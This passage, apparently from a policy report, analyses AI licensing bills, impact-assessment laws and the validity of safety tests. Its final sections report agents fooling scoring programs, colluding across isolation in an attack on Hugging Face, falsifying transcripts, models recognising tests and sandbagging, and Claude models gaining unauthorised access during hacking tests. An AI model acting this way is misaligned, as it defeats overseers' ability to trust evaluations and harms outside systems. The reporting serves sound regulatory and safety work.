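If officials do nothing, a model stays off the market under the MONITOR Act but can go on sale under either version of the FRONTIER Act. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for catastrophic risks. A company seeking approval must persuade the regulator that its model is safe enough. Under the July bill's emergency power, the Secretary must instead show that the model is dangerous, although the company holds most of the evidence.

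Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, because it combines direct government testing, binding standards and control over the pace of development, while the other two leave testing to private bodies. Their judgement seems right for risks inside a company, which a licence for public release would not cover. The draft's weakness is that most of it, apart from the emergency power, would take effect only after 18 months. Its sponsors emphasise moderation. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs describes the emergency authority as "targeted", for serious and immediate dangers, and Maloy says companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework".

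None of these bills is law, and with one Republican supporter among the three, none is close to passing.

### Secrecy and favouritism

The events of 2026 give people who oppose government permission on principle good evidence for their view. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any choke point for releases "will inevitably become a tool of political power", however good the intentions behind it. The Center for American Progress, which usually favours regulation, gives two hypothetical examples. Because the rules are secret, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats, or it could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it restricted the company's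 models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility.

Just Security argues that leading developers may prefer informal dealings with the White House to general rules, because they have access to officials and smaller competitors don't. It notes that the law firm A&O Shearman found no criteria for choosing trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early.

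The James Madison Institute proposes relying on voluntary testing by CAISI. Developers would share models with significant new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law. This would work well with willing companies, and several already take part. But the government would have no lawful way to stop a company that finds a serious problem from releasing the model anyway. In an emergency, officials would probably use whatever power they had, as they did in June. Officials can already block releases in practice, and without legislation there would still be no rules for when or how they may do so.

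A statute could reduce the danger of abuse without removing it. The July FRONTIER Act would require the government to give reasons for its orders, send Congress a copy of each within three days and publish the final ones. It would also provide for eventual review by a court. Yet the decision would belong to a cabinet secretary, who could ignore the specialist Under Secretary and would not have to publish provisional orders, so a company could come under pressure for weeks before the public learned of it. An independent commission whose members the president could not dismiss at will might be a better decision-maker, but the three main bills all place the regulator in the Commerce Department.

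Some secrecy is defensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them and criminals might learn from them. These risks justify hiding the tests, but not hiding who decides, how long a decision may take or what a company can do if the decision goes against it.

### Delay and capacity

Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the administration's moves threaten to slow American innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory. The delays so far have been short: 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited launch and its reported approval, and 19 days without Anthropic's models. A 30-day government review could run alongside a developer's own testing and internal use, adding little time. The trusted-partner stage could cause longer delays because it has no time limit. The concern about Chinese competitors has some merit because the framework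 does not cover open models, and restricting an American model may send customers to a foreign one that nobody has reviewed.

Stopping a model after launch does more damage than delaying it briefly beforehand. On 12 June, businesses that had built products on Anthropic's models lost access to them without warning. An emergency power alone would leave customers exposed to the same sudden loss, which is an argument for some examination before release.

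Such an examination needs enough qualified examiners. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a proposed requirement to test models before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to examine, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch.

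Supporters of IVOs expect competition to keep the checking up to date. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". But a market with about five customers gives each one a lot of influence, and a verifier known for strictness may find no work. The July bill tries to counter this: an IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate protections, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report on the market every year.

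The same bill weakens the accountability that Freedman wants by protecting an IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. An injured person could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, no small organisation might be willing to assess a frontier model, since one disaster would bankrupt it. But accountability would then rest almost entirely on the threat of losing a licence, which depends on an alert regulator.

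A shortage of IVOs could have opposite effects under different bills. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO starts no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity to take a client. If no IVO qualifies, the duty never starts, and developers can release models without an IVO's examination. If the MONITOR Act made approval depend on an IVO's work, a shortage would keep both safe and dangerous models off the market, and Congress would soon face pressure to weaken the requirement.

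### Free speech and administrative law

A developer might argue that requiring a licence to release an AI model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether that protection extends to a model's weights, which nobody writes and almost nobody can read. The government's position is stronger when it restricts a model's actions, such as breaking into computers, than when it restricts the content of a model's output. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release. Such a demand would be very hard to defend in court, and a published, narrow definition of catastrophic risk would make it easier to recognise and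 resist.

Even where a government may license speech, the Supreme Court has required strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film licensing, it held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and that a court must be able to review a ban promptly. If judges applied this standard to AI models, the July FRONTIER Act would only partly meet it. The Secretary carries the burden at the hearing, but a company can wait six weeks for ordinary court review. The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the law itself or to the Secretary's authority under it, so a company that argues only that the order against it violates free speech might have to wait.

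Administrative law also normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons that a court can examine. The July bill applies this procedure to all the Under Secretary's rules. The unpublished framework did not go through it, which may be lawful for a voluntary arrangement. But if officials used the framework to refuse a release, a court would ask which statute allowed them to do so. A law like the MONITOR Act would provide that authority. Companies could still challenge individual refusals as arbitrary, and the regulator would need test results and stated criteria to defend them.

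## What must be assessed before AI is used for high-stakes decisions about people?

Laws on hiring, credit, benefits and policing base the duty to assess an AI system on what it is used for, so even a simple formula that ranks job applicants can fall under them. The organisation using the tool often has to write the assessment, because the harm depends on how it uses the tool and on whom.

As of December 2026, two of the best-known laws on high-stakes AI decisions require no assessment, because the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. Canadian federal departments, US federal agencies and organisations under European data protection law already had to carry out assessments, and New York City requires audits of hiring tools. The available counts suggest that many assessments are missing, partly because organisations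 decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

### The EU's rules on high-risk systems

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The Act divides the assessment work between the provider, which develops the tool, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the tool's life. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System*, the provider first identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, then estimates how serious they are and takes measures against them. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 9* explains, but the provider decides whether it is.

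Before selling the tool, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks the tool against the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers do this themselves for every category in Annex III except biometrics. Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management, compares its technical documents with the requirements and checks its design process. The Commission may later require outside assessors for the self-assessed categories.

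Assessing an AI system is difficult for its provider when another company made the underlying model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a recruitment system that uses an outside company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The provider of the recruitment system is responsible for compliance, but the model's developer may keep the necessary technical information secret. A provider that cannot find out what data the model was trained on will struggle to show that the data does not disadvantage women.

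The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. If a city council and a car maker buy the same hiring tool, only the council must complete the assessment.

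The council must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the tool and what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya makes consulting the affected groups optional.

The council then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. It does not have to wait for a reply, and Article 27 sets no level of harm that would rule out the use. The authority can act against a dangerous system under other articles. The Act's list of breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million covers other deployer duties but not this one, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends largely on national law.

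These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the requirements start on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. It also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection assessment in the assessment required by Article 27.

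Older systems may be exempt for much longer. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell new copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from reworking products already in use, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

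### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers federal departments but not private companies. Before a department uses software to make or support an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to grant a visa, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score on this online questionnaire determines which safeguards the department needs.

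Some questions add points for risk, for example if the decision is hard to reverse or affects vulnerable people. Others give credit for mitigation, such as consulting experts, testing the data for bias and keeping records. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's level: Level I up to 25%, II up to 50%, III up to 75%, and IV above that. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the risk score is reduced by 15%.

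Suppose a department plans to use software to decide applications for a disability benefit, and the software's risk score is 54%. That puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the software before it operates. If the department earns 80% of the mitigation points, the deduction brings the score below 50%, and the software falls to Level II. It may then decide applications without direct human involvement, and the deputy head no longer has to approve it. At Level IV, the software would need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

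The score therefore has consequences, and the department must publish the results online. But the department answers the questions itself. In the example, a few generous answers about consultation and record-keeping would remove the requirement that a human decide each case, even though good records do not correct a wrong refusal. The fixed deduction also applies only from 80% of the mitigation points, so a department with 79% gets none of it.

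### The US rule for federal agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in conditions close to real use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not develop the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the risk.

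The memo gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet its requirements. This is a stronger consequence than any in Article 27, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. For example, the officer could waive testing for a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims if taking the tool offline would halt the agency's work. The officer works for the agency that wants to use the tool, though OMB must receive notice of each waiver.

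The public does not automatically see the assessment, and small pilot projects can avoid the requirements. The rule is also easy to change because an administration can replace such a memo without Congress. M-25-21 replaced a memo from the Biden administration.

### Colorado drops the assessment

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have covered private companies that used AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It would have required them to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination and to complete an impact assessment every year. The attorney general could have demanded to see the assessments, but companies would not have needed approval to use a system.

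Colorado's legislature first postponed the Act from February to June 2026. The Act drew heavy criticism from industry and a challenge in federal court, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* includes a table comparing the two laws, which lists the governance duties under the new law as "None".

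The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A tool's developer must tell the companies that use it about its intended uses, its known limits and the categories of data behind it. A landlord who uses such a tool to score prospective tenants, for example, must post a notice about it and, after rejecting someone, explain within 30 days what part the tool played. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and may not simply defer to its score.

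These rights help the rejected applicant more directly than an assessment in the landlord's files would. But they apply only after a rejection, and an explanation given to one applicant cannot show that the tool rejects disabled applicants twice as often as others. Someone would have to compare many decisions to find that pattern, and the new law doesn't require anyone to do so.

Enforcement may also start slowly. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. LawFuel reported in June that a court order in a case brought by xAI paused enforcement of both the old law and the new one until after a ruling, which had to wait for the state's final rules. In October the attorney general's office was still consulting on draft rules. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*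 (2026), the office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear.

By contrast, California's privacy law requires businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal data. The state's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

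| | Who completes the assessment | Who sees it | Can it stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider; also public bodies and some private deployers | Mainly the authorities | The provider must find the remaining risk acceptable; deployers need no approval |
| Canada's directive | The federal department | The public | Yes, if the system is at Level III or IV and does not get approval |
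| US memo M-25-21 | The federal agency | Mainly the agency and OMB | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| Colorado's 2024 Act, repealed | The company using the tool | The attorney general, on request | No approval needed |
| Colorado's new law, from January 2027 | Nobody | Not applicable | No |

### New York City's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The law relies on employers to disclose their use of these tools, which they must do by publishing a summary of the audit and notifying applicants.

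The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish this result and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could cite the ratio in a discrimination case.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job seeker would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants. This does not show that the remaining employers broke the law, because some probably used no such tool and others may have concluded that the law did not cover theirs. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because they could not tell these employers apart from those that ignored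 the law.

The city's enforcement did not resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected 75% of the calls. Applicants are also unlikely to complain when an employer publishes no notice, because they won't know that software scored them.

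### Missing assessments in Canada and Europe

Canada's record is also incomplete, even though its directive covers only the government. *The Globe and Mail* reported in 2021 that the Department of National Defence had used AI hiring services to evaluate candidates for executive posts without completing the questionnaire. In 2024, Joanna Redden and her colleagues published a register of 303 automated tools that public bodies in Canada had used or tried. By then, the federal government had published fewer than 30 assessments. Many of the tools fell outside the directive, for example because they did not help make decisions about individuals, so the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rules. Outsiders cannot calculate that number because departments do not publish a list of the tools they consider exempt.

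Since 2018, Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to complete a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The organisation must describe the planned use, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to address them. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection authority, which normally has eight weeks to advise and can ban the use.

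In July 2020 the British government admitted that it had launched England's Test and Trace programme, which collected health and contact details during the pandemic, without the required assessment. It made the admission after the Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, threatened legal action.

Regulators have sometimes intervened when an assessment was inadequate. In July 2022 Denmark's data protection authority banned the municipality of Helsingør from using Google's laptops and software in its schools, because the municipality had not adequately assessed the risks to pupils' data. The authority suspended the ban in September so that the municipality could fix the problems. In Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, the regulator issued a preliminary notice in October 2023 over Snap's assessment of its chatbot, My AI, which had been available to all Snapchat users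 since April. Snap revised the assessment, which should have come before the launch, and the regulator closed the case in 2024.

These cases show that a regulator can make an assessment matter, but only once it learns of the problem. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish their assessments, or to file them with a regulator unless a high risk remains. *Risk Assessments*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, warns that without transparency, assessments can become "an ineffective box-checking exercise". EPIC wants organisations to publish at least a summary, though it accepts that publication alone does not make a system safe.

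### Deciding whether the law applies

All these laws must separate serious uses of AI from trivial ones, and most let the organisation make the first judgement about whether it is covered. This lowers compliance because the answer often depends on facts that only the organisation knows, such as how much weight its recruiters give to a score. Employers also have an incentive to decide that they are not covered, because those that are covered must pay for an audit and may end up publishing evidence against themselves. Deciding that the law does not apply usually costs nothing and leaves no public record.

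The organisation can also change its procedures to avoid the law. New York City's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the score a weight of 40%, and an interview and a written test 30% each, therefore needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 35% for the score, 35% for the interview and 30% for the test, it no longer needs one, although the tool still influences every decision.

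Colorado's new law is broader and applies if the score is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, so it would probably cover the employer under either set of weights. Companies can still argue about what counts as minimal, and the law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. Crenshaw wants the state to narrow the draft rules' presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. Such a presumption can help regulators because the company then has to explain why its tool falls outside the law.

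The EU lets a provider conclude that a tool listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. Tools that profile people cannot be exempted, which rules out most software that ranks job applicants by their personal characteristics. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the tool and register the tool in an EU database, so authorities at least know who has claimed it and can ask for the reasons.

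The omnibus kept this register but no longer requires providers to include a short summary of why their tool is not high-risk. They need only state the legal condition they rely on. The European Union justified the change as a way to cut costs while keeping registration for public accountability. The saving is small, since providers must write out their full reasons anyway. Without the summary, a job seeker or researcher who finds the tool in the database will have little basis to question the exemption.

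## How do laws make sure that an assessment is sound?

Most of the laws on frontier models do little to ensure that an assessment is sound. The EU's Code of Practice does set standards for the tests behind an assessment. California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe their tests truthfully but don't set a standard for how good a test must be, so a developer can obey all three state laws and still base a release on a poor test.

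An assessment can fail because the test measures something other than the danger, because a good test does not predict how the model behaves after release, or because nobody independent checks the developer's work. Fixing one fault does not fix the others. For example, an outside evaluator who repeats a badly designed test will get the same misleading score.

### Measuring the right thing and predicting what happens

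Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and gives the model a multiple-choice exam in virology. The exam measures factual knowledge, but the novice's main obstacle may be practical laboratory work. The score could therefore overstate how much the model would help, or understate it if the model is good at explaining why an experiment went wrong. A hacking test also loses construct validity if a model can pass by tampering with the program that marks the test.

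Predictive validity is how well a result forecasts a later outcome. For example, a test in which a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests has high predictive validity if the model also refuses about 99% of the dangerous requests that real users send. Validation means checking that an instrument measures or predicts what it should. Researchers can validate a bail score by tracking what released defendants do, but developers of frontier models can validate only their forecasts of the more common kinds of misbehaviour.

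In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether simulated conversations could predict how a model would behave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. They had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of a tool. After the release, they counted again in real conversations. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted it 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance.

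For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. The simulation also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix. SB 53 does not require developers to publish such forecasts and check them later, although doing so would help outsiders judge whether a company's tests work.

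### The EU's standards for tests

Appendix 3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting. External validity, which is close to predictive validity, means that the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside that setting. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same methods. The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate each, such as using large enough samples (though it sets no minimum size), keeping test questions out of the training data and documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

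The Code also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a hacking task on its first attempt, without tools, might succeed with good software and 100 attempts. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. It must match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools the model will have in ordinary use. Signatories must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging. If a company relies on protections such as filters to make a risk acceptable, it must also test those protections under attack.

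Evaluators need suitable expertise. The Code's examples include a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field. The company must give evaluators enough staff, computing power and time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Where appropriate, evaluators should also have access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest protections.

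Both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers. This helps keep the test questions secret, so the company cannot easily train the next model to pass their tests.

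A company can skip the external evaluation if its model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Otherwise, it can do so only if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

These are the most detailed quality standards in any of the frontier rules. But they depend on terms such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art", so a regulator can enforce them only if it knows what the state of the art is.

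### What the US state laws say about quality

SB 53, as archived by AGORA, requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but does not require it to adopt any particular standard. The framework must also address the use of outside assessors, as it must under New York's law, but Latham & Watkins calls this item a "self-described policy commitment". A transparency report could lawfully state that no outside evaluators took part.

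The closest thing to a quality standard in SB 53 is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company gives its model one attempt at each hacking task and reports that the model lacks dangerous hacking ability. If its engineers had found that ten attempts doubled the success rate, the attorney general could argue that the report was misleading. If nobody at the company had tried ten attempts, the case would be harder, because the attorney general would have to show that relying on one attempt was unreasonable. The law therefore gives companies a clearer reason to disclose weaknesses they know about in their tests than to look for new ones.

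| Legal text | Standard for the test | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | State-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | The Commission may evaluate the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Validity, reproducibility, elicitation and adequate resources | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| California and New York frontier laws | None; the developer describes its methods | None; the developer describes its use of outsiders |
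| Illinois frontier law | None; the developer describes its methods | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| China's question-bank test | Minimum samples and pass marks | Optional |
| US memo M-25-21, for federal agencies | Conditions close to real use | A reviewer at the agency who did not develop the system |

### Keeping promises and being safe

Illinois's yearly audits assess compliance rather than safety. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, but need only report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

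A company might promise in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about pathogens and to release the model only if it answers fewer than 60 correctly. If a model answers 45 correctly and the company releases it, a compliance auditor can inspect the records and confirm that the company kept its promise. Someone checking whether the model is safe would have to ask whether the questions cover the hardest steps in making a weapon, whether better prompting would raise the score to 90, and whether 60 is a sensible limit. A company could therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model, or fail one because of missing paperwork for a harmless model.

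Compliance audits are useful because auditors can rely on records, two auditors will usually reach the same conclusion, and companies have a reason to keep their promises. A safety check requires more judgement, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The independent verification organizations (IVOs) proposed in Congress would make such judgements. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which directs state officials to study whether a system of IVOs would work (DLA Piper, 2026).

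### What 10,000 clean tests show

Even a well-designed test says little about very rare failures. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n for large n.

If testers run 10,000 trials and see no dangerous answer, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people then use the model 100 million times, the expected number of dangerous answers could be anywhere from zero to about 30,000. To lower the bound to one expected dangerous answer in 100 million uses, testers would need about 300 million trials without a dangerous answer.

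This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the failure rate stays constant and that the testers notice every failure. If the 10,000 trials are rewordings of only 100 scenarios, they may provide little more information than 100 independent trials. The bound would then be about 3%, or 3 million failures in 100 million uses. If the testers notice only half of all failures, the original bound doubles. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately and keep trying until something works, so the model's failure rate against them may be far above the bound. Testers can partly compensate by choosing harder requests than most users would send, but the bound may then overstate the failure rate in ordinary use.

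Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, yet 100 million real conversations would produce about ten such failures. They suggest including more of the conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting the estimate statistically. But this works only if testers know which conversations those are, and a model with new tools may fail in situations that no earlier conversation contains.

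Tests of ability avoid part of the problem. If a model cannot guide a novice through an essential step, even after determined attempts to elicit that ability, nobody has to estimate how often it would do so. Poor elicitation is a serious flaw in these tests because it can make a dangerous ability look absent.

### Models that recognise tests

A test also predicts little if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on how reliably they rated test transcripts as more test-like than real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than the company's older models. Needham and colleagues (2025), using different transcripts,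 found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

The contrast was even larger in OpenAI's study. GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, often made the tests recognizable. Signs of test recognition were about as common in the simulated conversations as in real use, differing by a factor of at most 2.6.

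A model that can recognise a test when asked might not notice one unprompted, or might notice but not act differently. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit. But models do sometimes mention unprompted that they are being tested. In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

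During a test, a model may behave better if it detects signs that someone is watching, or worse if it detects signs that its actions have no real consequences. The Code partly addresses this problem by listing a model's ability to tell whether it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk. SB 53 has no comparable provision for routine tests.

### Tests that led to real intrusions

In 2026, several evaluations caused the kind of harm they were meant to measure. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a hacking test at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The test's designers had accidentally included some tasks that could not be solved as specified. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring program. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way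 to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. A pass might show skill at cheating instead of the hacking ability that the test was meant to measure, and some of the transcripts that an auditor would use to tell the difference are partly false.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after further study it concluded that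 the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing their tasks and had acted recklessly.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permissible solution. Anthropic later simulated such an exercise. Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic advises caution about these rates because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified the situation as simulated.

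The case also shows how a developer can overlook weak evidence of a problem when deciding what to release. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them without certain exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, though a compliance audit might have found nothing wrong with the decision to release it.

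Realistic tests are the most informative but also the most dangerous. The Code calls for evaluators to have access to the least protected version of a model and to test it with the tools it will have in real use. It also requires sandboxes to contain models, but a sealed environment may look artificial, making it easier for the model to recognise the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one test, and that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A law that requires more testing should also set rules for containing the tests.

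### Outside evaluators and access

Outside evaluators can find mistakes that a company overlooks or prefers not to see, but they often get limited access, information and time. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, three investigators spent six days on the company's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, excluded its planned fixes from the scope and could redact non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable".

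METR stands by its conclusions, but it disclosed that while drafting the report, it had considered the risk that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this. The European Commission already has such a right, and California's AB 1 would give one to embedded evaluators. For the incidents at Anthropic, METR has a voluntary agreement that runs for at least eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information.

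Giving more people access to an unprotected model increases the risk of leaks or misuse. Access also does not guarantee a good test, as the incident at the UK institute suggests.

### Monitoring and reassessment

Monitoring after release can reveal failures that testing missed, because 100 million uses provide far more evidence than 10,000 trials. However, it usually finds them after the harm has begun, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. A developer also cannot monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

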